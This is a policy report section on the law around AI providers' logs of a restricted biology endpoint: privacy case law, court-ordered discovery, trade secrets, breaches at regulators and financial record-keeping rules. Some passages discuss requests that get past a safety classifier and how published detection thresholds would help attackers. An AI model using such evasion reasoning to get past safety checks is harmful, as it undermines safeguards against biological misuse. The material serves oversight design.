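A law that ordered AI providers to log every user's API calls would resemble the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which the Court of Justice struck down in Digital Rights Ireland (2014). The directive required telecoms companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court objected that it covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any crime, and made no exception for communications covered by professional secrecy. It also didn't require a court or independent body to approve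 access, or ensure that the data stayed in the EU.

In Tele2 (2016), the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to national laws. It ruled that countries could not order general and indiscriminate retention of telecoms data to fight crime, but could order targeted retention to fight serious crime. Later judgments allowed general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security.

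A state-ordered log of every call to a chatbot would be open to the same objections, especially if it stored the text. The Court of Justice found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact partly because companies did not have to keep the content of messages. Storage location could also be a problem. OpenAI lets customers choose a region for storing their content, but metadata may be stored outside that region. A legislator would have to address this expressly.

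The biology log, by contrast, covers 400 organisations that applied for access to a dangerous tool and can use other models for ordinary questions. Its main purpose is to check the provider, whereas the telecoms records existed so that police could investigate the callers. Tele2 also relied on a directive about communications services, which probably doesn't cover an AI endpoint, although the underlying rights to privacy and data protection apply to any EU law.

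These differences would matter less if police could search the log freely, or if legislators extended it to every AI service. The retention rule should therefore list the restricted endpoints it covers and require independent approval before anyone opens a logged conversation, as the two-person rule and split keys described earlier would.

### What the US Constitution allows

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. The Supreme Court has treated an order to keep records differently from an order to hand them over.

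In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), banks and a civil-liberties group challenged a law that made banks keep customer records, including copies of cheques. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that keeping the records was not itself a search because the government still needed legal process to obtain them. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that the government seizes the information when it forces the bank to make the copy. Under the majority's view, Congress could probably require the biology provider to keep a log.

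Inspection is harder to justify. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because the city could punish a hotel for refusing without first giving it a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the register. An AI regulator could provide for such a review by issuing a written demand that the provider can contest, and ordering the provider not to alter the logs until the dispute is settled. The regulator could then use the countersigned log heads to check whether the provider had altered them.

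Some closely regulated businesses have weaker protection. The Supreme Court said in Patel that it had recognised only four such industries, including gun dealing and mining, and declined to add hotels. Dangerous AI endpoints might qualify if Congress licensed them, but a regulator would be unwise to count on it.

Shultz and Patel concern the businesses' rights. Customers long had little protection, because under the third-party doctrine people could not expect privacy in information they had given to a company. But in Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to long-term records of a mobile phone's location.

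The Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in Chatrie v. United States. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, with about two hours of Chatrie's location data. The Court held six to three that this was a search, even though the period was short and Chatrie had switched the tracking on (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The majority reasoned that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have applied the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had chosen to share the data.

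Chatrie is about location data, and courts have not settled how far it extends to other digital records. A conversation with an AI model can reveal at least as much as two hours of someone's movements, so police would be sensible to get a warrant before asking a provider which users had inquired about a particular virus. A regulator counting late reviews in numbered records is doing something quite different. The situation would be closer to Chatrie if the regulator linked a conversation to a named researcher, and much closer if it passed the result to the police.

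### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The Fourth Amendment does not restrain private parties in a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers joined the case. It shows how far a court can go in opening logs that users thought were private or deleted.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, found that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so, and required the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion. OpenAI said at the time that this included calls to its endpoints, except those under zero data retention. The duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025.

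The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. The final sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers and calls to endpoints, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says it also left out temporary and deleted chats.

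In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats and hand over only the relevant ones. It argued that, on the publishers' own estimate, 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in December ordered it to give the same chats to the authors in a related class action, as OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records.

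District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he reasoned that even chats containing no copied material could help OpenAI's fair use defence, and that three safeguards protected users: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the material. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. The Supreme Court gave that kind of argument little weight in Chatrie six months later, though that case concerned government searches.

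In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This brought the total number of chats ordered to 108 million. The order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) required the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details.

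The publishers still say they got too little. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of chats, continued deleting chats after the preservation order, and removed so much from the sample that it was "unusable". OpenAI had told the court earlier that it routinely compresses old chats for storage. A tamper-evident log of each chat and each deletion could have shown how many chats were missing and when they were deleted, without revealing what anyone wrote.

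The case shows that the biology provider may be unable to keep its promises to customers about deleting data, because a court can suspend a deletion schedule, including the destruction of keys. Data are safely out of a court's reach only if the provider has already destroyed them or never had them. A US court order also does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a provider with European users could face conflicting duties.

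### Referrals to the police

Providers also read users' conversations on their own initiative. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not telling them. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had worked with mental-health, behavioural and police experts to refine its criteria for referrals.

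OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published days after the apology, describes how automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and serious cases go to a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it didn't say which countries were involved, how many cases led to charges or how the number compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Nobody can tell from the total whether the company refers too many people or too few. OpenAI has promised a report every six months, starting in early 2027.

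Rijo also describes a case from Brazil. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his prompts without ChatGPT's replies. A log with hashes of both prompts and replies would let the defence show that a reply existed and check any text that OpenAI later supplied.

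Referrals are separate from the demands that governments send to OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, authorities made 620 requests for account information and other non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The corresponding figures for the previous six months were 224, 75 and 10. OpenAI's policy is to disclose data only under valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025).

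### Whether the log becomes a surveillance store

Civil-liberties groups have good reason to worry about a log like this, because once it exists, people will want to use it for other purposes. Google built its location database for its own services, and police later searched it thousands of times a year. EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026) calls those searches dragnet surveillance because they start with a place and collect data on everyone nearby. Police could search a call log in a similar way, by looking up everyone who had asked a particular question. Researchers who feared this might avoid legitimate questions about dangerous diseases, which would harm the public.

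One reply is that the log is narrow. It covers 400 vetted organisations, and US regulators have already cut back the personal data in their much larger database of share trades, which a later section describes. This reply is fair for now but would weaken if providers restricted more of their models, so the law should require a fresh decision before the log covers another endpoint.

Deleting logs quickly is the most reliable way to protect privacy, because nobody can demand a conversation that no longer exists. Google eventually moved location histories onto users' devices, so it no longer has them to hand over when served with a warrant. But deletion destroys evidence against the provider. Keeping the flagged calls and a random sample is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves several thousand conversations a day exposed.

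A provider's promise to use the log only for compliance would not bind a court. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, despite the company's deletion policy. A statute can give stronger protection. US law restricts individual census answers to statistical use, and in Baldrige v. Shapiro (1982) the Supreme Court held that this protected raw census data from disclosure in civil lawsuits. Congress could give the call log similar protection, with an exception for imminent danger to life, so that inspectors would know what to do if they came across a planned attack while checking review times.

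Automated checks reduce the number of people who read the conversations and can sometimes replace a referral. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. But a program that scans every prompt for signs of a biological weapon could scan for political opinions after one update. The regulator and the customers would have to approve each version of the code, as in the enclave design described earlier. The approved list of things to look for should be public, except for items that would help someone evade the check if published.

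## What trade-secret and security limits allow

Privacy law protects the people who appear in the log. The log also contains companies' secrets and text that could help someone make a weapon. A provider that wants to avoid an inspection can cite any of these as a reason to refuse, so a regulator needs to know whose secret each item is and what harm a leak would cause.

### Whose secrets the log contains

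| Material | Whose secret | What a leak could do | Does it become less sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal threshold, hidden instructions, list of restricted requests | Provider's | Let a rival copy the safeguards or an attacker avoid them | Partly, once the provider replaces them |
| Customer names and call volumes | Mainly the provider's | Help a rival poach customers or estimate revenue | Yes, over months |
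| Research, code and business deals in conversations | Customer's | Let a rival file a patent first or trade on a merger | Usually, once the customer publishes or the deal closes |
| Dangerous instructions in responses | A matter of public safety | Help someone make a pathogen | Hardly |
| Requests that got past the safeguards | Provider's, and a matter of public safety | Show an attacker what to type | Only once the provider fixes the weakness |

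One conversation can fall into several rows. For example, a vaccine laboratory's questions about a virus may be both confidential and dangerous to the public. The laboratory's consent to publish its research doesn't make the text safe to release.

### The legal tests applied to three fields

EU law takes its definition from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Information is a trade secret if:

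1. people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it;
2. it has commercial value because it is secret;
3. whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The federal definition in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code is very similar, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, breaks it into much the same three steps. The US version also requires that the information be valuable because someone else could profit from it if they knew it.

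The sample record gives a refusal threshold of 0.80. This probably passes both tests if the provider limits who can see it, because a rival building its own biology model could use it to avoid a lot of trial and error. But the threshold is worth little without the classifier, since another classifier might score the same request completely differently. The provider has a much stronger trade-secret claim to the classifier, threshold and list together than to the threshold alone.

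The record also identifies the customer as Organisation 212. The directive's introduction mentions customer information as something businesses protect. If Organisation 212 has announced that it uses the model, its name is no longer secret. The full list of 400 customers could still be secret, because the test applies to information "as a body" as well as to each item.

The third field is the decision, "Refused; flagged for review at 14:07:33". Together with the later review record, it shows that the provider missed its 24-hour deadline. The provider would rather hide this, but knowing it is unlikely to help a rival build a better product, so a trade-secret claim would probably fail in the US. The claim is slightly stronger in the EU, where the directive's introduction treats information as valuable if acquiring it unlawfully would harm the holder's business interests. Even there, Article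 5 protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, which could cover an engineer who exposed false reviews.

### Why a trade secret does not stop an inspection

A genuine trade secret mainly limits what a regulator may do with information after seeing it. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place all rules that require companies to give information to public authorities, and it treats a disclosure as lawful if the law requires it. If the Commission properly demands flagged conversations, the provider can therefore hand them over without infringing its customers' trade secrets. The Commission must still keep them confidential.

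Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, contains the Act's main confidentiality duties. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, but also public security and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

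In the inspection of the 24-hour rule, a request for one week's full metadata should meet the "strictly necessary" standard, because inspectors can't find missing flags without it. A request for all seven million conversations from that week probably would not. After the case, the Commission would have to delete the conversations it had unlocked. It could keep the log heads, since they contain no conversations.

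Article 78 imposes duties on the authorities that request and receive information, but doesn't give providers a right to refuse. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that it still gives companies too much room to obstruct, because they can claim confidentiality with little evidence and the authority may have to go to court before it sees anything. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting. The concern about delay is reasonable, and a deadline would help.

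The EU Court of Justice has also limited such claims in data-protection law. In CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned. Gauci notes that an authority or court, not the company, must decide whether secrecy justifies such a refusal, weighing the competing interests in each case. The ruling concerned a person's rights under the GDPR, but a regulator should presumably be able to see at least as much as that person.

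### What an accused provider may see

When a case could end in a fine, the accused provider has a right to see the evidence, which may include other organisations' secrets. Suppose Organisation 88 gives the Commission receipts and conversations about an unpublished vaccine, and a rival AI company explains how its staff review flags. The accused biology provider needs to be able to challenge this evidence, but the Commission shouldn't show it the rival's methods.

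Under Article 8 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the provider gets every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of named outside advisers (lawyers, economists and technical experts) can see the documents without redactions but may not show them to the provider. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must inform the Commission. The Commission can require advisers to read sensitive documents on its premises, which would suit documents containing dangerous text. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document from the advisers too.

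Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for whoever supplied a document to:

- mark the secrets in it;
- justify each claim;
- provide a redacted version;
- describe what each redaction covers.

If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. If the Commission rejects a claim, it must allow a week for objections. If it then decides to disclose the information anyway, it must wait at least another week.

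These deadlines discourage companies from marking everything confidential, but they could hurt customers. The provider will supply many of the conversations in the file, and it has little reason to spend days marking other companies' secrets. A passage it leaves unmarked could then appear in a published decision. The Commission can ask the provider to identify the customers whose secrets a document contains, but the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to consult them. The provider's contracts with customers should therefore require it to warn them in time.

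### Freedom of information requests in the US

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. A journalist could use it to check whether the biology provider kept its promises, but a rival could also use it to look for the provider's customer list. The act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

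For decades, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit to the government as confidential only if its release would interfere with the government's work or cause the company substantial competitive harm. That changed after the Argus Leader newspaper asked how much each shop received per year from the federal food-stamp programme. An appeals court found the yearly totals too coarse to reveal much about a shop's profits, stock or strategy and ordered their release, according to Justia's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018). In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

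The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions. An agency can give an assurance of confidentiality in a regulation or on its website, or rule it out by announcing that it will publish the information. Before collecting any figures, a US regulator of AI endpoints could therefore list those it will publish and promise to keep the rest private.

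Two appeals courts have since narrowed the exemption. In Seife v. FDA (2022), one held that the exemption applies only if release threatens some competitive harm, though the harm need not be substantial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022). In a 2023 case about the names of companies that supplied a drug for federal executions, the other court ruled that information must itself concern trade or profit to qualify, and that the prospect of bad publicity does not make it commercial, as Varadarajan explains in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*.

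For the biology endpoint, the threshold and call volumes would probably still qualify for the exemption. The number of late reviews is less likely to qualify. Varadarajan cites a 2021 ruling by a New York trial court that details of a company's compliance programme, including its internal analysis of misconduct, were not commercial information.

Exemption 4 is poorly suited to protecting dangerous text. A criminal's successful attempt to get around the classifier is not obviously anyone's commercial information, yet releasing it could do more harm than releasing the customer list. Other exemptions cover classified information and some law-enforcement records. Congress could remove the doubt by specifically protecting this material by statute, since the Act exempts records that another law keeps secret.

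Under section 1905 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, officials who disclose confidential information without authorisation face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. The section covers trade secrets and companies' processes, operations and confidential statistics, according to the text in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a database of federal prosecutions, showed only two cases under this section for the 2026 fiscal year, which may mean that officials rarely leak or that prosecutors rarely pursue those who do. The section is aimed mainly at federal staff, so a regulator that hires outside auditors should put equivalent duties in the auditors' contracts.

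### When hackers break into the regulator

The providers' best argument against giving a regulator copies of their logs is that thieves beyond the reach of legal penalties could steal them. A provider can monitor its own servers and shut them down during an attack, but it can't do either with the regulator's servers and may not hear about a breach there for months. If the provider and the regulator each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%. A single breach at a regulator with logs from ten providers could also expose all ten sets. Some of the damage would be permanent, because a laboratory can't make leaked results secret again, although a provider can replace a leaked threshold in an afternoon.

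Hackers have already stolen confidential company information from a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system US companies use to file financial reports. Companies can submit test files beforehand to check that the system will process them, and some include real, unpublished earnings. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, copied such files in 2016 and passed them to traders, who made at least $4.1 million by trading before at least 157 earnings announcements. In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, SEC chairman Clayton (2019) recalls learning of the intrusion only in August 2017 and acknowledges that no system can be entirely safe.

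The EDGAR breach supports the providers' argument, but it also suggests a remedy. The SEC could have used made-up earnings to test whether a file would load, and those numbers would have been useless to the traders. Similarly, a regulator doesn't need the text of conversations to count late reviews at the biology endpoint.

A more recent breach is a closer parallel to the biology endpoint because the information at risk stays useful to attackers for longer. Intruders had access to the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US banks, from May 2023 to February 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The OCC (2025) told the banks that the intruders got in through an account with administrator privileges. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the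 intruders spied on more than 100 email accounts. Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer security, though it was not yet clear whether the intruders had taken any. A list of requests that fool a biology classifier would be similarly valuable to attackers.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, but the OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank information. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, said the banks' decision signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". AI providers are therefore right that giving regulators copies is dangerous, but that isn't a good reason to refuse on-site inspection.

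Their argument against publishing detection rules is also strong. If a public report revealed that the biology provider investigates any account with ten refusals in an hour, a careful attacker would stop at nine. Knowing how a classifier works is a large part of what someone needs to fool it. Security engineers generally prefer systems that stay secure when opponents know everything except a secret key, partly because outsiders can then find mistakes, but a classifier has no such key. Outside researchers can still look for mistakes under a confidentiality agreement.

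### Giving the regulator less to lose

Inspectors can read the most sensitive material in the on-site room described earlier. They also have to keep dangerous prompts and descriptions of weaknesses out of their messages and draft reports, because intruders at the OCC read its email. An independent custodian should hold an encrypted copy of the relevant records for open cases, since hashes can't restore records that the provider destroys before an inspection.

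Between inspections, the regulator needs only the hourly log heads and some counts, such as the number of late reviews. The SEC took a step in this direction with Form N-PORT, on which investment funds report their holdings. Fund companies had warned that pooling the data would make the SEC a target, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Modifies Form N-PORT Filing Timeline* (2019). In February 2019 the SEC dropped a plan for funds to file each month's report within 30 days (SEC, 2019). Funds now keep the monthly data and file three months together, up to 60 days after the quarter ends. January's holdings can therefore reach the SEC as late as 30 May, when they are much less useful to a thief. The funds must still provide the data promptly if the SEC asks, according to JD Supra's *New Rules, Proposed Rules, Guidance and Alerts*.

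A dishonest fund could alter its January figures before filing them in May. At the biology endpoint, the hourly log heads would expose a similar change to the provider's logs, so the regulator can leave the data with the provider longer without trusting the provider more.

Some information also becomes safe to publish after a delay. A rival can do little with last quarter's call volume, for example. But the length of the delay has to depend on the material, because a request that still gets past the classifier is as dangerous after three months as on the first day, and instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to release.

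### A quarterly statement for the public

Margoni and King (2026) describe a similar division in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, in which sensitive information goes to a few recipients in confidence and information essential to public accountability is published. The biology provider could follow the same division by publishing a statement like this three months after the end of each quarter. The figures in it are all invented.

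| Item | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved organisations at the end of the quarter | 400 |
| Calls in the log | 92 million |
| Logged calls without a valid approval | 0 |
| Listed requests that the classifier recognised and flagged | 450,800 |
| – refused | 391,000 |
| – answered for an approved project | 59,800 |
| Flags recorded as reviewed within 24 hours, excluding known false records | 444,335 (98.6%) |
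| Flags reviewed late | 3,620 |
| Flags never reviewed | 1,480 |
| False review records found by the regulator | 1,365 |
| Listed requests found in a random sample of 92,000 unflagged calls | 9 |
| Regulator's undeclared test calls | 736, all found in the log |
| Calls by the provider's own staff | 61,000 |
| Calls made under an exception | 12,400 |
| Changes that weakened a safeguard | 1, reported to the regulator the same day |
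| Log head at the end of the quarter | 9f27… |

The nine missed requests suggest that between about 4,000 and 17,000 got past the classifier during the quarter. The public should know this, but the statement omits a breakdown by type of request because it would show attackers where the classifier is weakest. It also omits customers' names, the threshold, the wording of the restricted list and all conversations.

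Only the regulator and the witnesses should get the hourly log heads, because the record counts in them would let rivals track the provider's traffic through the day. Publishing one head per quarter would still reveal the total number of records, but the appeals court's view of yearly food-stamp figures suggests that such a coarse number reveals little about a business.

The regulator should recompute the provider's counts from the log before publication and should itself supply the figures for false reviews, sampled calls and test calls. The 736 successful tests make it unlikely that the log is losing more than about 0.4% of calls at random. They wouldn't reveal a hidden 401st customer, so the statement's figure of zero calls without approval covers only logged calls.

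## What financial record-keeping rules show

Under the arrangement described so far, the biology provider keeps its own log and the regulator asks for what it needs. US stockbrokers have kept records for inspectors on similar terms since 1948, under what is now the SEC's Rule 17a-4. They also report every order in US shares and share options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Both systems have had expensive problems. Brokers' staff discussed business on their own phones, so the firms' archives did not include their messages. The CAT cost several times its original estimate and collected personal data that the SEC later decided it did not need.

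### What Rule 17a-4 requires

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account. A companion rule, 17a-3, lists the records it has to make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form it must keep them. These are some of the periods in the US government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*:

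| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of purchases and sales; ledgers | Six years |
| Business communications, including internal memos; bank statements; written agreements | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
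| Articles of incorporation and minute books | Life of the firm |

Some of these periods start when a document goes out of use, which would suit the biology provider's approvals. Organisation 212's approval dates from 1 June 2026 and covers calls until 31 May 2027. If every record expired five years after its creation, the approval would disappear in June 2031, but the last calls under it would stay in the log until May 2032 and look unapproved for almost a year.

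Under the entry on unusual activity, a firm doesn't have to keep its reports if it can produce them again on request. But if it has changed its computer system in the past 18 months and can't reproduce the original report, it must run the old data through the new system and explain each change. If it can't do that either, it must supply the settings it used at the time. The biology provider would face the same problem after replacing classifier 7.1 with 7.2, because the new classifier would flag different calls. It would be simpler to require the provider to keep a working copy of each old classifier.

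### From write-once storage to an audit trail

From 1997, brokers that kept electronic records under Rule 17a-4 had to use the write-once format described earlier. The SEC added an alternative on 12 October 2022. The change took effect on 3 January 2023, with a compliance date of 3 May, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that technology had changed too much to keep write-once storage as the only option.

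Firms can still use write-once storage. If they choose the alternative, their system must keep a time-stamped audit trail of:

- every change to a record and every deletion, whole or partial;
- when someone created, changed or deleted it;
- who did so, where that applies;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

If an employee at the biology provider changed the start of Reviewer 17's review from 16:20 to 13:20, this rule would require the system to keep both start times, the employee's name and the time of the edit. An inspector could then restore the original record. The rule still allows honest corrections, such as fixing a mistyped time.

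The rule does not require signed hashes or outside witnesses. A firm with full control of its system could presumably rewrite a record and its audit trail together, so the audit-trail alternative is no safer against a dishonest firm than write-once storage.

The audit trail also doesn't have to include every draft. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that a broker must keep a daily record of its purchases and sales, but the audit trail doesn't have to cover each update to that record during the day. That is sensible for a running total, but at the biology endpoint it could let someone change the record of a late review before the end of the day without leaving a trace. An AI rule should therefore treat each review record as final once the software writes it.

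Rule 17a-4 also requires the system to check automatically that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This check would detect the loss of emails the archive had already received, but not emails that never reached it.

### A named person who must hand over the records

Even a perfect archive is of little use to an inspector if the firm refuses to open it or claims that it can't. Rule 17a-4 therefore requires someone to sign an undertaking, a written promise to supply the records. The firm files the undertaking with its examining body, which for most brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator.

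The person who signs can be a senior executive with access to the records or an outside party with no ties to the firm. Before 2022, only an outside party could sign. The signatory promises to give the SEC, self-regulators and state regulators the information they reasonably request. If the firm fails to download a record and its audit trail in a readable form, the signatory must take reasonable steps to do so. An executive can name up to two officers as substitutes and up to three specialists to help, but remains responsible.

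At the biology provider, the head of safety could sign the undertaking, which should cover the log, the review records, the conversations with their salts, and any keys needed to read them. The executive would then find it hard to blame a failure to produce records on an absent engineer or a database that nobody knew how to search. If the executive had ordered the false reviews, an outside party would be more reliable, perhaps the custodian who already holds a share of the decryption key. But this would give hackers one more target.

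#### What a cloud host would have to promise

Many brokers store their records on another company's servers. Under Rule 17a-4, that company must also sign an undertaking. In the traditional version, it promises to let the SEC examine the records during business hours and to supply complete copies promptly. A cloud company that stores encrypted files for thousands of businesses would have difficulty promising this, because it may be unable to read them.

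The 2022 amendments added a lighter version for brokers that can reach their records without the host's help. The host acknowledges that the records belong to the broker, and promises not to obstruct the SEC's access and to help with it "within its ability". The broker stays responsible for the records whatever the host agrees to.

If the biology provider rents servers, its cloud host could sign the same undertaking. A host that holds only encrypted conversations could hand them over, but the regulator could not read them without the key. The undertaking would still be useful if the provider refused access or deleted its account, because the host could preserve the files while the regulator obtained the key elsewhere.

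Customer storage, which Anthropic and OpenAI now offer or plan to offer, is harder to fit into this scheme. The provider can't reach a laboratory's conversations without the laboratory's help, so the lighter promise would not be enough. Each of the 400 organisations would have to promise direct access as a condition of approval. By analogy with Rule 17a-4, the provider would also remain responsible if a laboratory lost its conversations. Providers would object that they designed customer storage to avoid holding this material. A reasonable compromise would make the provider test every month whether the regulator could retrieve a record from each customer, and make the customer responsible for what it stores.

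The rule also requires a broker that leaves the business to keep its records for the rest of the required period, and the lighter undertaking obliges a cloud host to help a trustee winding up a failed firm. An AI provider could fail too, and its customers might still hold dangerous answers that somebody needs to trace.

### The messages that never reached the archive

Rule 17a-4 covers all communications relating to a broker's "business as such", including those on a trader's own phone. Firms archived company email and approved chat systems and told staff not to use anything else for business, but often failed to enforce the ban. The industry calls business conversations on unapproved systems "off-channel communications".

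The first large case, in December 2021, concerned JPMorgan's broker-dealer. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, its employees discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of these messages. The employees included managing directors who were supposed to enforce the ban on using these channels for business. The firm paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

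SEC staff discovered the practice during other investigations. When they asked the firm for documents, it had often not searched its employees' phones. Investigators reportedly found some of the missing texts by getting them from another person in the conversation.

The SEC then asked other firms to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of bankers and traders. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of more than $1.1 billion. By late 2024, the SEC had charged over 100 firms, with penalties of more than $2 billion, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion in separate penalties.

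The archives could have passed every technical test. A write-once disk or a complete audit trail would have correctly shown that nobody had altered the company's emails. Similarly, if a second route to the model at the biology endpoint bypassed the logging software, the logs could pass every test and still omit the requests sent through that route.

The cases also suggest a gap in the biology log described so far. In the invented inspection, a manager asked an engineer for a script to close flags. If the manager had asked by text message, no record of calls or reviews would contain the request. A regulator could require the provider to keep staff messages, on any device, about flags, exceptions and access to the model. But the brokers' experience shows that such a rule is hard to enforce, and reading employees' private phones is intrusive.

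#### What has changed since 2025

The SEC settled with 12 more firms in January 2025, for about $63 million, a week before the change of administration. Its new leaders have prioritised fraud and harm to investors, and the agency appears to have moved away from large groups of off-channel cases. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already criticised the policy in 2024. As of July 2026, the rule's text still required firms to keep the messages.

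Once messages are gone, nobody can show that they were harmless, though critics of the cases fairly point out that many probably were and that no firm can control every text its employees send. If the penalty for a missing record is smaller than the penalty for the misconduct it would have revealed, the firm is better off without the record. An AI regulator could reduce this incentive by treating an unlogged call as unapproved unless the provider can prove otherwise. It could also reward providers that report their own gaps. In September 2024, the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own off-channel messages.

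### A central record of every order

Unlike Rule 17a-4, the Consolidated Audit Trail requires brokers and exchanges to send a record of every order, change, cancellation and trade to one database, so regulators don't have to ask each firm for its records.

Regulators previously had to combine data from several sources. Since the late 1980s they have sent brokers electronic requests known as blue sheets, which brokers normally answer within ten business days. But blue sheets cover only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). They don't help much with spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead the market and cancels them before anyone can trade. The database includes cancelled orders, just as the biology log needs to include refusals.

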